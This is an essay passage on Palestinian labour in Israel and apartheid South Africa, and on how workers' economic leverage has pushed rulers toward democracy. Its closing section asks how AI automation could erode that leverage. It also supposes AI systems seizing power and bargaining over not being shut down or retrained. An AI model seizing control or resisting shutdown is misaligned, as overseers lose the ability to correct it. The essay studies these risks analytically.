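| March 2001 | under 55,000 |
| 2010 | 78,000 |
| 2022 | 193,000 |
| 2024 | 31,000 |
| 2025 | 44,000 |

Some of these counts include East Jerusalem or the settlements, the Israeli communities in the occupied territories, so small differences between years mean little.

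In 1987 nearly 40 percent of employed Palestinians from the territories worked in Israel, but they made up only about 7 percent of the people working there. If the crossings had closed for good that year, Israeli builders and farmers would have suffered most, because Palestinians made up 49 percent of employees in construction and 45 percent in agriculture, but the rest of the economy, the civil service and the army could have carried on.

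### Strikes in the first intifada

The first intifada, a Palestinian uprising against Israeli rule, began in December 1987. Its leaders called general strikes and told people to stop working in the settlements. They mostly avoided asking workers to quit their jobs inside Israel, because so many families had no other income. Workers stayed home on strike days, and army curfews kept many home on other days.

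Israeli builders and farmers lost a good deal of work to these strikes, but the number of Palestinians with jobs in Israel stayed between about 105,000 and 110,000 in the first three years. Each strike was short because the strikers were poor, which was also true of South African stayaways, but unlike a stayaway it left most of the country's workplaces running.

The uprising probably helped bring about Israel's recognition of the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993. The cost of policing the territories and the attention the uprising drew abroad likely mattered much more than the shifts Palestinian workers missed. Some South African businessmen lobbied for negotiations with the ANC, but Israeli contractors never became a similar lobby for Palestinian political rights and instead lobbied to hire other workers.

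### Closures and permits, 1991–1993

Until 1991 most Palestinians could enter Israel under a general permit. That January the government began to require individual permits, and during the Gulf War it shut the crossings for several weeks. Construction nearly stopped, according to bpb's *Labour migration*. The government tried to fill the jobs with newly arrived Soviet immigrants, but few wanted the work.

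In March 1993, after a series of killings of Israelis, Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin imposed a general closure that no later government fully lifted. From then on the system worked roughly like this:

1. An Israeli employer asked for a permit for a particular worker.
2. The security services checked him. Married men above a minimum age had the best chance, because officials thought them less likely to carry out attacks.
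3. If he got the permit, it usually tied him to that employer, much as a pass tied an African worker to his job in Johannesburg.
4. After an attack, or on some holidays, the army could close the crossings even to people with valid permits.

A worker who quarreled with his employer could lose both his job and his permit to enter Israel. Brokers also sold permits, often taking a large part of the worker's wage. The ILO estimated that in 2022, 59,000 of the 113,000 Palestinians who worked in Israel or the settlements with a permit had got it from a broker.

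### Workers from Romania, Thailand and China

The closures gave the state more control over Palestinian workers but left contractors unsure whether their crews would arrive each morning. When contractors complained, the government let them recruit abroad. It issued about 10,000 permits for foreign workers in 1993, about 70,000 in 1995 and roughly 100,000 in 1996. Romanians and later Chinese worked mostly in construction, Thais on farms, and Filipinos in home care for the elderly. Over the same years, the number of Palestinians working in Israel fell by almost half.

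This first replacement did not last. From 1997 the government let more Palestinians back in, and employers hired them even though foreign workers were now available. After 1998 Palestinians made up more than 31 percent of construction employees and foreign workers less than 24 percent. Many Palestinians knew the trade and spoke Hebrew, and contractors did not have to house them.

The second intifada began in September 2000, and the government cut Palestinians' work permits again. By March 2001, according to the World Bank, fewer than 55,000 Palestinians were working in Israel, down from 136,000 the summer before. Foreign workers stayed. The OECD paper *Reforming policies on foreign workers in Israel* reports that in 2007 they made up 8.7 percent of the private-sector labor force, and that 40 percent of them had no permit.

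### Did the foreigners take Palestinian jobs?

Palestinian unemployment rose when Israel closed the crossings and fell when it reopened them. It was about 24 percent in 1996, about 12 percent in 1999, when many Palestinians had gone back to work in Israel, and about 31 percent in 2002. It is harder to tell how much of this was due to foreign workers and how much to the closures. Employers hired more foreigners when Palestinians could not come, so the number of foreign workers would rise as the number of Palestinian workers in Israel fell, even if no foreigner took a Palestinian's job.

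In *The Labor Market Costs of Conflict*, Miaari and Sauer (2006) followed individual Palestinians through repeated labor surveys and compared their work and pay with the number of closures and foreign workers in each quarter. They used changes in the number of permits the government had issued instead of the actual number of foreign workers. They found that both closures and foreign workers reduced Palestinian employment in Israel and average monthly earnings. Foreign workers had the larger effect because they stayed, while closures ended after days or weeks.

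*Competition, substitution, or discretion*, a later study, found that foreign workers did not affect Palestinian employment. The disagreement is partly about what to count as the cause. The government issued permits for foreigners largely because it was closing the crossings, so researchers cannot use the permits to fully separate the effect of foreign workers from that of the closures. Miaari and Sauer themselves say that the effect of foreign workers includes a permanent effect of the closures. The return of Palestinian workers in 1997–2000 suggests that foreigners alone did not keep them out. But without foreign workers, contractors would have pressed the government much harder to keep the crossings open.

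### A partial return, 2010–2023

Palestinian employment in Israel grew again for more than a decade. In *Expansion of Palestinian employment in Israel and its characteristics*, the Bank of Israel estimated that the number of West Bank residents working in the Israeli economy had doubled in four years to about 92,000 in 2014, or 2.2 percent of employees. The bank added that Palestinians had become more reliable because they could get to work more regularly, which reduced one of foreign workers' advantages over them.

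By 2022 the number of Palestinian workers had doubled again, to 193,000, and they had gained no political rights. Israeli builders needed them more each year, but the workers had no practical way to strike. Any of them could lose his permit, and few could earn as much at home. Even in 2025, a Palestinian working in Israel earned an average of 294 shekels a day, compared with 136 in the West Bank.

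### October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, led an attack on Israel that killed almost 1,200 people and took some 230 hostages. Israel went to war in Gaza and barred nearly all Palestinian workers. The number with permits fell from 113,000 in 2022 to 14,000 in 2024. Thousands of Thai farm workers also flew home, because the attackers had killed or kidnapped dozens of Thais.

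Israeli construction lost 124,000 workers, more than a third of the total, within a few months. That left 235,000, about as many as ten years earlier, according to a Finance Ministry review reported by the Israeli news site ynet (2026).

The government then set out to replace the Palestinians permanently. In May 2024 it allowed foreign workers to make up as much as 3.3 percent of the population, or about 330,000 people today. It first recruited through agreements with other governments and later let private companies recruit as well. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces housing crisis due to reliance on foreign workers* reports that by August 2026 Israel had a record 250,000 foreign workers, with and without permits. Its percentages imply roughly 66,000 Thais, 54,000 Indians, 30,000 Chinese and 28,000 Sri Lankans.

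Construction employment recovered in two years. At the end of 2025 the industry had 387,000 workers, 8 percent more than before the war. Foreigners filled many of the jobs, and so did Israelis, especially Arab citizens.

### Two accounts of the exclusion

The Israeli government says that it cannot safely let large numbers of Palestinians into its towns after October 2023, and that it should stop depending on their labor. The Media Line's *Foreign Workers Replace Palestinian Labor in Israel, Face Hurdles* gives both reasons. The second would hold even if the danger passed. In late 2023 the army and the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, favored letting some West Bank workers return, partly because they feared the effects of mass unemployment there, but ministers refused.

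Palestinians say the exclusion punishes people who had nothing to do with the attack. Their union federation put the number cut off from their jobs at 280,000 in October 2026, the news agency WAFA (2026) reported. That is well above the ILO's count of everyone who worked in Israel and the settlements before the war, so it probably includes people who lost work in other ways. Palestinians also argue that decades of Israeli restrictions on their use of land, water and roads created the dependence Israel now wants to end. The ILO largely agrees that these restrictions eroded the territories' own economy.

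Some workers climb the barrier around the West Bank or get through it. Since October 2023 a UN office has recorded 17 Palestinians killed and 262 injured while trying to cross. Other workers have taken jobs in the settlements. In an investigation that ynet published in July 2026, the media organizations Wasla and Shomrim found low pay, uncompensated injuries and permits used to control people there.

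### The position in late 2026

A survey for the third quarter of 2026 found 52,000 West Bank residents working in Israel and the settlements, compared with more than 177,000 before the war, according to the Palestinian site Raya (2026). The Jerusalem Post's figure is 20,000, but the survey also includes people who work without a permit. West Bank unemployment was 28.1 percent, more than twice the 2022 rate. In Gaza, where the war destroyed most workplaces, unemployment had reached 85 percent a year earlier.

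Israeli officials disagree on whether the replacement has worked. In November 2026 the Housing Ministry asked for another 20,000 foreign construction workers because a labor shortage was delaying thousands of apartments and raising costs, according to The Yeshiva World's *BUILDING BOTTLENECK*. The Finance Ministry's economists wanted the government to reconsider bringing in more foreign workers. Builders had started fewer apartments, unsold ones were accumulating, and in September the industry employed about 20,000 fewer Israelis than at the end of 2025.

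Both ministries may be right, since a contractor can lack skilled finishers while the industry needs fewer workers overall. NEWSru.co.il (2026) reports that more than 800 contractors went bankrupt in 2026, but weak sales and expensive credit also hurt them, so the absence of Palestinian workers explains only part of the bankruptcies.

The new workers have also been harder to place and keep than the totals suggest. One large infrastructure project needed about 5,000 workers and got 370 foreigners, according to figures presented to a parliamentary committee and reported in July by the Palestinian broadcaster Ajyal (2026). About 44,000 foreign workers had left their workplaces in three years, some for illegal jobs in other industries. Assaf Adiv, who writes for an Israeli workers' organization, argues in *The Construction Industry in Israel* (2026) that the rapid replacement of Palestinians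 has made building sites more dangerous.

Israel now depends on workers recruited abroad, as South African mines once depended on workers from Malawi. But Israel recruits from at least eight countries, so no single government could disrupt its labor supply as much as President Banda disrupted the mines' in 1974, when he halted recruitment in Malawi.

### How far the comparison with South Africa goes

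| | South Africa in the 1980s | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling group's share of the population | Whites, about 15 percent | Jews, about half, counting Israel, the West Bank and Gaza |
| Workers without a vote for the national parliament | Africans, a large majority of the workforce | Palestinians from the territories, about 7 percent in 1987 |
| Supply from outside | Foreign miners, but few substitutes in factories and shops | Up to 330,000 foreign workers under the current ceiling |

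Israel's cap on foreign workers is higher than the largest number of Palestinians it ever employed. South African employers, by contrast, could not have replaced several million factory workers, clerks, nurses and shop assistants, although they could bring in Mozambicans to mine gold.

Replacing Palestinian workers all at once was still expensive. If they had all stopped work in 2022, they could have disrupted construction as much as the government did when it shut them out a year later, and the industry took two years to recover from that. But the Palestinians would very likely have given in first, because they would have had to live without wages for much of that time. When Israel shut them out, West Bank unemployment rose from 13 to 31 percent, and in 2025 the economy there was still 7 percent smaller than before the war. Israel's builders also lost money, but the government accepted the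 loss.

The comparison with South Africa fails because the workers wanted different things. Black South Africans demanded a vote in the country where they worked, and their employers could imagine living under the government they would elect. Most Palestinian leaders have sought a separate state, which would not have required Israeli employers to live under a new government. Many Israelis also feared for their lives if they gave up control of the territories, and contractors could not have overcome that fear by pointing to a labor shortage.

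War also makes it hard to tell how much Israel's ability to replace Palestinian workers mattered on its own. Israel might have shut them out after October 2023 even if it had found nobody to replace them. The 1990s provide better evidence, because the government reopened the crossings several times while it was recruiting abroad. Each time, Palestinians returned to their jobs, but employers kept a second source of labor, and the next closure did less damage to Israel's economy than the standstill of 1991.

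## Theories that trace democracy to rulers' need for workers

South Africa and Israel are only two countries, each with its own history of war, foreign pressure and fear. Since the 1960s, scholars have proposed general explanations of when rulers share power, and several start from who does the work and on what terms. South Africa is hard for these theories to explain because white employers' need for Black labor first led to the pass laws and only much later helped end white rule.

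### Why employers who need workers may coerce them

The American sociologist Barrington Moore argued in 1966 that democracy had poor prospects where landlords relied on the state to make peasants work for them. He called this kind of farming "labor-repressive". Landlords who hire workers on an open market may dislike their workers voting, but landlords whose workers would leave if the police stopped bringing them back have much more to lose from it.

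White South African farmers, who lobbied hard for influx control, fit Moore's theory well. But Moore expected urban businessmen to oppose the landlords, and South Africa's leading businessmen were mine owners who kept their own workers in compounds. His theory explains who resisted democracy better than it explains why they failed.

In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar explained why landowners would want to use force. Where land is plentiful and workers are scarce, landowners bid against each other for workers, and wages rise until owning land brings in little. Landowners who control the government can stop the bidding by forbidding peasants to move. On this view, rulers who need workers have a reason to take rights away from them.

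Before 1973, South Africa fit Domar's theory better than any theory of democracy. The government tightened the pass laws around 1950, when employers were short of workers, and Parliament repealed them in 1986, when mass unemployment had left employers with less need for them.

Scarce labor does not always lead to coercion, though. After the plagues of the fourteenth century killed much of Europe's population, serfdom spread in the east but declined in the west. *Contagious Coercion* (2023), a working paper on serfdom in the Baltics, points to a model that can account for both outcomes. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, begin with what a worker can expect if he turns down a job:

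value of refusing = outside option − coercion

A worker's outside option is the best he could do elsewhere, and coercion is the harm his employer can do him before he gets away. Suppose a farm worker could earn R10 a week in town, but the risk of arrest is as bad for him as losing R4 a week. He will then accept any job on the farm that is worth more than R6 a week to him.

A scarcity of workers has two opposite effects on coercion in this model. Fewer workers produce fewer goods, so prices rise, and employers gain more by forcing each worker to work hard. But scarcity also gives workers better alternatives elsewhere, which makes coercion less profitable. Coercion increases only if the first effect is larger. Western European serfs could escape to growing towns, while in the east the loss of population probably raised grain prices more than it improved serfs' alternatives. Klein and Ogilvie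 found that economic conditions helped shape serfdom in Bohemia, though politics could matter too.

South Africa also had growing towns, but the pass laws kept many farm workers and miners from taking better jobs there. The state paid for the police and courts, so coercion cost each employer little. The idea that scarce labor raises the price of what workers produce fits the farms, whose crops were selling well around 1950, but not the mines, because the price of gold was fixed.

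Acemoglu and Wolitzky also explain why coercion is rarer in jobs that require skills specific to one employer. Workers who expect coercion have little reason to learn such skills, because employers would coerce them more if they became more productive. This may be one reason South African manufacturers lost interest in the pass laws once they needed trained machine operators. But a manufacturer could want to end the pass laws without wanting his workers to vote.

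### Workers who organize

In 1992 Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens traced democracy largely to workers. They argued that capitalist growth weakens landlords and brings workers together in factories and towns, where they can form unions and parties. Their theory puts more weight on workers' ability to organize than on employers' need for their labor.

Workers' organization helps explain the timing in South Africa. Mine owners needed African miners in 1946 as well as in 1987, but African workers had few lasting organizations before the 1970s. The white miners of 1922 are harder to explain, because they were well organized but fought for the color bar. White workers already had the vote and gained from denying it to others, so the labor movement became a strong force for universal suffrage only after Black workers had built their own large unions.

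Even large unions could not win the vote by themselves, as the stayaway of June 1988 showed.

### Repression, concessions and promises

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson ask why rulers who face a revolt would give people the vote instead of money. Their answer, as Haggard and Kaufman (2012) summarize it in *Inequality and Regime Change*, is that the vote is harder to take back than a concession such as higher wages, which rulers may withdraw once the protests die down. Rulers who do not want to use force therefore face the same commitment problem as the ANC did in 1993.

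South Africa's government legalized African unions in 1979 but weakened them with a law in 1988. Union members had good reason to think that none of their rights were safe while only whites could choose the government.

Acemoglu and Robinson also argue in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that regimes are more likely to change during recessions, because rich and poor both have less to lose from turmoil then. South Africa's weak growth in the 1980s fits this argument, although the revolt was partly why growth was weak.

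South Africa's inequality is a bigger problem for Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. They expect rulers to concede democracy mostly at middling levels of inequality. In a fairly equal country, few people demand democracy. In a very unequal one, the poor have more to gain from it, but the rich have more to lose and are more likely to fight it. They also expect democracy to be unstable in very unequal countries, because the rich have more to gain from a coup. Yet South Africa was one of the most unequal countries in the world in 1994, and its democracy has lasted more than thirty years.

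The political scientist Carles Boix also expects the rich to resist democracy when inequality is high, but he thinks their resistance depends on what they own as well. People who can move their money abroad have less to fear from voters, because a government that taxes them too heavily will drive the money away. Farmers and mine owners cannot move their land or ore, so they should resist longer than bankers or manufacturers. South Africa's white farmers did resist. Anglo American led the way in talking to the ANC even though it could not move its mines, but it also owned factories, so its behavior is not clear evidence for or against the theory.

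Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, links democracy to the kind of workers employers need. The factories of the first industrial revolution relied on unskilled workers, and in Britain labor's share of national income fell from around 60 percent in 1800 to 45 percent by 1845. Twentieth-century factories needed people who could read instructions and repair machines. In industries such as American iron and steel, the proportion of "common laborers" fell by half between 1910 and 1931. Boix argues that wages rose and incomes became more equal, which made it easier for owners to accept universal suffrage.

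South African employers also came to need more semi-skilled workers between 1960 and 1980, shortly before white rule ended. But mass unemployment kept a broadly prosperous working class from forming, so owners had to accept universal suffrage in a country that was still extremely unequal.

### Wood's account: a revolt the government could not end

Wood argues that how the rich get their income matters more than inequality. She calls South Africa and El Salvador "oligarchic societies", in which owners relied on the state to coerce their workers. She distinguishes economic elites, who own productive wealth, from regime elites, whose power comes from state office. The two groups had different interests but stayed allied because owners needed the state's coercion. When reformers in El Salvador's army tried to change the system, hard-line officers overthrew them with the owners' encouragement.

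This gives Wood an answer to the puzzle of inequality. If owners can make money without coercion and keep their property, they can accept democracy even in a very unequal country. In her account, they come to accept it in four steps:

1. Poor and excluded people keep rebelling. The government can contain the revolt by force but cannot end it.
2. The rebels' leaders become people without whom no settlement would last. Wood calls them an "insurgent counter-elite".
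3. The revolt, and the government's measures against it, cost owners so much that many come to prefer a compromise. They press the government to negotiate.
4. The rebels accept the existing distribution of wealth in return for the vote, and owners accept elections in return for constitutional protection of their property.

In El Salvador, guerrillas supported by many peasants fought the army to a stalemate. The two sides made peace in January 1992 and held the country's first inclusive elections in March 1994, a month before South Africa's. By then El Salvador's economy depended less on export farming and more on services and manufacturing, so its elites had less need for coerced farm labor.

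Economic dependence matters most in the last step, because strikes, boycotts and sabotage destroyed income that owners and workers produced together, so both could gain from a settlement. In *An Insurgent Path to Democracy*, Wood contrasts this path with most transitions in Latin America and southern Europe, where the main actors were rival factions of the elite.

### An illustrative calculation

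A revolt can change what elites prefer, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a country produces 100 a year, and 60 of that depends on workers without a vote. Repression costs the elites 10. When the workers rebel, strikes destroy 30 percent of the output that depends on them, or 18, which raises the elites' losses under repression to 28. Democracy would end both the strikes and the repression, but voters would tax away 25. The elites therefore lose less under repression before the revolt and less under democracy once it begins.

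| Situation | Calculation | What the elites keep |
|---|---|---|
| Minority rule without strikes | 100 − 10 | 90 |
| Minority rule with strikes | 100 − 10 − 18 | 72 |
| Democracy | 100 − 25 | 75 |

The elites concede because they would keep 75 by conceding and only 72 by holding on. They would hold on if strikes destroyed less than 25 percent of the dependent output, or if they expected voters to take 30 instead of 25. This is why guarantees for property can make a settlement possible.

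If only 7 of the 100 depended on the excluded workers, the elites would still have 83 after a complete strike, and they would not concede. Israel was in roughly this position in 1987, judging by the Palestinian share of its workforce, though the Palestinian share of output may have been different.

The elites' decision also depends on how long they expect the strikes to last. If they think one more year of repression will end the revolt, they expect to keep 72 this year and 90 in every later year, which is much better than 75. White South Africans could reasonably believe this in early 1987, when the state of emergency seemed to have worked, but the revival of the opposition in 1989 made it harder to believe.

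However, the example treats the elites as one person. A factory owner might be happy to trade 72 for 75, but a cabinet minister would probably lose his job.

### Did the revolt change what owners wanted?

Wood supports her argument with interviews with people on both sides and statistical analysis of economic data. Investment is useful evidence because owners build factories only when they expect them to make money for many years, whatever they say about politics in public. *Distributive Conflict and Regime Change* (Haggard, Kaufman and Teo, 2016), which cites her work, reports that foreign and domestic investment fell as conflict grew in South Africa's townships and workplaces. The main business organizations then pressed the government for political reform, a free vote and an end to racial exclusion.

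The fall in investment fits Wood's argument, but it cannot show how much of the fall the revolt caused. Wood treats the tougher sanctions as a result of the government's repression, which makes the revolt partly responsible for them. That is reasonable for the 1980s, but it cannot explain why manufacturers' profit rates were already falling twenty years earlier.

The link between owners and the government is weaker, because Botha largely ignored the businessmen who wanted him to negotiate. But slow growth also left the government with less money for soldiers, schools and subsidies, so the revolt could pressure ministers even when they ignored business.

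Wood's account still fits South Africa better than the other theories do. It explains why owners supported coercion for so long, why many stopped, and why they could accept democracy before the gap between them and their workers had narrowed much. It explains less about why de Klerk acted in February 1990, when the Soviet retreat had made a settlement look safer.

### How many countries fit?

If democracy usually comes from pressure by the poor, that pressure should show up in most countries that became democratic. Haggard and Kaufman checked this for the years 1980 to 2000 by studying every transition in two standard datasets. They counted a transition as the result of "distributive conflict" if it met two conditions:

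- Poorer people, or groups that represented them, protested at least partly over economic grievances and threatened the rulers' hold on power.
- The rising cost of repression appeared to be a reason why the rulers compromised or left.

Between 55 and 58 percent of the transitions met both conditions, depending on the dataset. Haggard and colleagues later extended the period to 2008 and found that about half did, 42 of 79 transitions in one dataset and 36 of 73 in the other. They counted doubtful cases in the theories' favor, including Mongolia, where they did not think economic conflict was central.

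In the other half, rulers gave way mainly because of foreign pressure or splits within the elite, or because they expected to keep much of their power. In Taiwan, the ruling party controlled a gradual opening and had good reason to think it could win elections. Pressure from below is therefore a common route to democracy, but rulers have often conceded without much of it.

The predictions about inequality did worse. About 30 percent of the transitions between 1980 and 2000 happened in the most unequal third of countries. Most of these involved strong pressure from below, conditions in which Boix, like Acemoglu and Robinson, expected rulers to choose repression. In their review of the research, *Democratization During the Third Wave*, Haggard and Kaufman (2016) note that Acemoglu and Robinson later cast doubt on the evidence for their own claims about inequality. Haggard and Kaufman conclude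 that looking for a single theory of democratization is probably a mistake.

South Africa shows how rough the data can be. Haggard and colleagues classify its transition as a distributive conflict, but one of their two datasets dates it to 1992, two years before Africans could vote. The other omits it, apparently because it counts a country as a democracy only after the governing party has lost an election, and the ANC had not lost one. The test counts riots, land seizures and armed revolts as well as strikes, so it does not measure whether rulers needed the rebels' work.

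The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue instead that democracy comes from groups that are growing richer but have no political power, and want protection against rulers who could take their income and property. In data from 1850 to 1993 and a second sample from 1955 to 2004, they found that unequal landownership made democracy less likely but that rising income inequality made it more likely. They interpret the result for income inequality as a sign that a new business class is challenging the old landowners.

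This does not fit South Africa very well. English-speaking businessmen had grown rich without controlling the government, but they could already vote. Black people had a rising share of income and could not vote for the government, but most were workers or unemployed and had little property to protect. Apartheid had kept the Black business class small.

Evidence about who protests is more favorable to theories that emphasize workers. In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) recorded which social groups dominated opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006. Democracy followed more often when industrial workers dominated a movement than when other groups did or when there was no mass movement. This result held when they accounted for other explanations, while the evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. Their summary, *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*,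 reports that peasant movements rarely led to democracy.

Industrial workers may have succeeded partly because they could stop production. Dahlum and colleagues emphasize that these workers could also coordinate protests through unions, international labor networks and social democratic parties. Because unions can organize marches as well as strikes, we cannot tell from the study how much employers' need for these workers mattered.

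## What happens to this leverage if machines do the work

South African farmers replaced tenants with tractors, and Israeli builders replaced Palestinians with foreign workers, but both still needed somebody to do the rest of the work. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) ask what would happen to ordinary people's leverage if rulers needed almost nobody. Their argument runs like this:

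1. Rulers share power partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.
2. AI and robots could eventually do most of the work, produce most of the income that governments tax, and do most of the fighting.
3. Rulers would then lose one of their reasons for sharing power.

The third step follows from the first two, but it doesn't mean democracy would end. Haggard and colleagues found that rulers have often conceded without much pressure from below.

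### How the argument developed

Carles Boix had already linked democracy to the kind of workers that factories needed. His *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021) extended this to two possible futures. In the first, AI replaces everyone except very highly skilled workers. In the second, it replaces everyone, and the owners of capital receive all the income from production. Boix thought the first more likely and expected rich democracies to cope. He was more worried about poorer countries, because companies that no longer need cheap labor can move their factories back to the countries where their customers live.

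*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is more pessimistic. It distinguishes the influence people exert deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, from the influence they have because governments and companies cannot run without them. The second kind is easy to overlook because no society has ever lacked it. People could lose it without anyone plotting to take it away. A company that keeps humans in charge of every decision may lose business to a faster competitor that does not, and governments face similar pressure from rival states.

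Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a simpler economic case in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Silicon Valley companies have done their programmers' laundry because programmers were hard to find, and governments build schools because educated people pay more tax. If AI did the work more cheaply, neither companies nor governments would get a return from investing in people.

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, goes through the main explanations of democracy and asks which of them automation would undermine. He doubts that fear of armed citizens was the driving force, since countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. He gives more weight to educated workers and mass armies. Most European countries passed their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments were asking people to fight and pay higher taxes. Machines could reduce the need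 for both soldiers and educated workers. He admits that modern democracy is too recent to provide many cases for testing any of this.

### The strike example with fewer workers

In the earlier example of a country that produces 100 a year, strikes destroyed 30 percent of the output that depended on workers without a vote, repression cost the elites 10, and democracy would have cost them 25. Now suppose machines reduce the part that depends on those workers from 60 to 10 and change nothing else:

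| Output that depends on the excluded workers | Lost to strikes | Elites keep under repression | Elites keep under democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 18 | 72 | 75 |
| 50 | 15 | 75 | 75 |
| 10 | 3 | 87 | 75 |
| 10, with a complete strike | 10 | 80 | 75 |

With these numbers, the elites have a reason to concede only while the workers account for more than half of output. Once the workers' share falls below 15 percent, even a complete strike would not give the elites a reason to concede.

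The example leaves out several things that could change the result. Robot police might lower the cost of repression below 10. Democracy might cost the elites more than 25, because voters without wages would probably demand higher taxes. Workers who saw the change coming could also strike while 60 still depended on them.

The example also starts from minority rule, but in a democracy the elites would first have to take the vote away. Ruling alone would give them 87 a year instead of 75, a gain of 12. If a coup was likely to fail or to cost them more than they could expect to gain, they would do better to keep elections.

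### Which pressures on apartheid would still work?

The 1988 stayaway was effective because employers could not replace two million people within days. Training a person takes years, but a company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computers it runs on. People who repair power stations or build data centers would keep their leverage until robots could do that work. But they might be few enough for a ruler to buy their loyalty, much as South African employers won over white artisans with better-paid jobs.

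Black South Africans' spending money came largely from wages, so consumer boycotts would lose much of their force if machines did the work. People living on a government grant could still refuse to shop somewhere, but the government could cut the grant. Kulveit and colleagues note that redistribution would give the state economic leverage over its citizens as citizens lost theirs over the state. Drago and Laine add that companies might come to trade mostly with one another, with governments and with the very rich.

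Foreign pressure might outlast workers' leverage. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that running AI on a large scale depends on a handful of suppliers, such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Refusing to sell chips to a country that depended on AI could hurt it more than the oil embargo hurt South Africa. But foreign banks stopped lending to South Africa in 1985 mainly because the township revolt made them fear for their money. If a ruler could prevent revolts, lenders would have less to fear, and any embargo would depend on foreign governments still caring how he treated his people.

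Soldiers' refusal to obey played little part in the end of apartheid, because the army stayed loyal. Conscription did put some of the burden of white rule on white families, and a robot army would spare them that. Machines would change more in countries where rulers cannot count on their own forces. Police and soldiers can refuse to shoot, and officials who dislike an order can carry it out slowly. AI systems would also have no neighbors to drive them out, as township residents drove out Black councilors and policemen.

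Moral pressure does not depend on anyone's labor. Exclusion from international rugby, for example, bothered white South Africans whether or not they employed anyone. But moral pressure works only on rulers who care what others think of them, or who need supporters who do. AI could also help rulers shape opinion. *Extreme power concentration* cites a British government study in which AI models were more persuasive than expert canvassers, though a ruler's opponents could use the same models.

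Armed revolt was already a weak threat in South Africa, and AI surveillance would make revolt even harder. Boix reports that China had 176 million surveillance cameras by 2017, and that many could turn a passerby's features into data. But von Knebel discusses a forecast that rebels will be able to get autonomous weapons within two decades. Rebels might not defeat an army with these weapons, but they could make it harder to rule by force. Terrorists would be able to get the same weapons.

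### Human rulers and AI rulers

The discussion so far has assumed that the rulers are people who use AI. AI systems might instead hold power themselves, either because they seized it or because companies and governments gradually handed over more decisions to them than could be taken back. Ordinary people would lose the leverage their work gives them in both cases, but the prospects for a negotiated settlement would differ.

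Human rulers would still grow old, quarrel with rivals and fear prison. If something first made them want a way out, amnesty and protection for their property could help persuade them to step down, as similar promises did in South Africa.

The equivalent of amnesty for AI systems might be a promise not to shut down or retrain a system that gave up control. The promise would matter only to a system whose goals gave it a reason to avoid being shut down. People could also break the promise once they had regained control, which is the same commitment problem the ANC faced in 1993.

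Property guarantees are harder to apply to AI systems. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers "A-corps", companies that humans own and AI systems act through, and points out that an owner would be little inclined to let the company's assets serve goals that only the AI had. A real guarantee would therefore have to give an AI system wealth that people could not take away. That might make the system more willing to give up other kinds of power, but the wealth would still leave it with a good deal of power.

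If AI systems were the new rulers, people would ask them for guarantees, as white South Africans asked their new rulers. But AI systems could seize a mine they already ran without losing its engineers, so it could earn as much as before. If AI systems also made the investments, there would be no human investors to scare away. People's property would then be safe only if the AI systems wanted to respect it or had no choice.

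### What oil states show

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already live on money that their citizens do little to produce. *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2018) explains the theory that oil money frees rulers from depending on citizens for revenue, and so from pressure to give citizens a say in government.

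The evidence for this "resource curse" is disputed. Oil countries are less democratic on average, but some may have been authoritarian for reasons that predate their oil industry. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2008) therefore followed changes within each country over long periods, and found no sign that dependence on oil or minerals undermined democracy or made transitions to it less complete. In the version published in 2011, they argue that earlier studies covered too few years and did not properly account for lasting differences between countries.

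Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross then reexamined the same data in *The big oil change* (2014). They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. In the 1970s many governments in developing countries nationalized their oil industries and began to collect the profits themselves. Lall, who used a different statistical method to fill the gaps in the data, agreed with Andersen and Ross.

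More support comes from countries where oil production declined. *Declining Oil Production* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) covers 36 countries where it had fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after production peaked, 33 of them had become more democratic. After fifteen years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the trend elsewhere, and by about 20 points among larger producers.

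On balance, oil money has probably helped dictators stay in power since about 1980. This supports the AI argument for existing dictatorships but is weaker evidence that established democracies would fall. Masi (2024) found that income from resources such as oil weakened governments' ability to raise taxes, but not where institutions already limited the executive's power. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

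Not all oil dictators neglect their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person from 1995 to 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 deaths per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine make this comparison and cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that attributes such differences to how threatened rulers feel. If so, Omanis got better hospitals even though their rulers didn't need their labor, but perhaps only because they were a possible threat. A ruler with reliable robot police might not feel threatened, and so might lack this reason to provide for the public.

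Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, and its ruler has some reason to prepare for the day the oil runs out. But a government can seize an oil field much more easily than it can stop software and know-how from moving abroad, so AI companies might limit a ruler's power more than oil companies do.

### Why democracy might survive anyway

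Many people already have the vote, and rich countries have rarely lost it. Boix counts 69 collapses of democracy between 1800 and 2007, half of them in countries with an income per person below $2,500 and none in a country above $10,000. He expects elections to correct some of the damage, because politicians who ignore millions of displaced workers may lose their seats. *How to Count AIs* assumes that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

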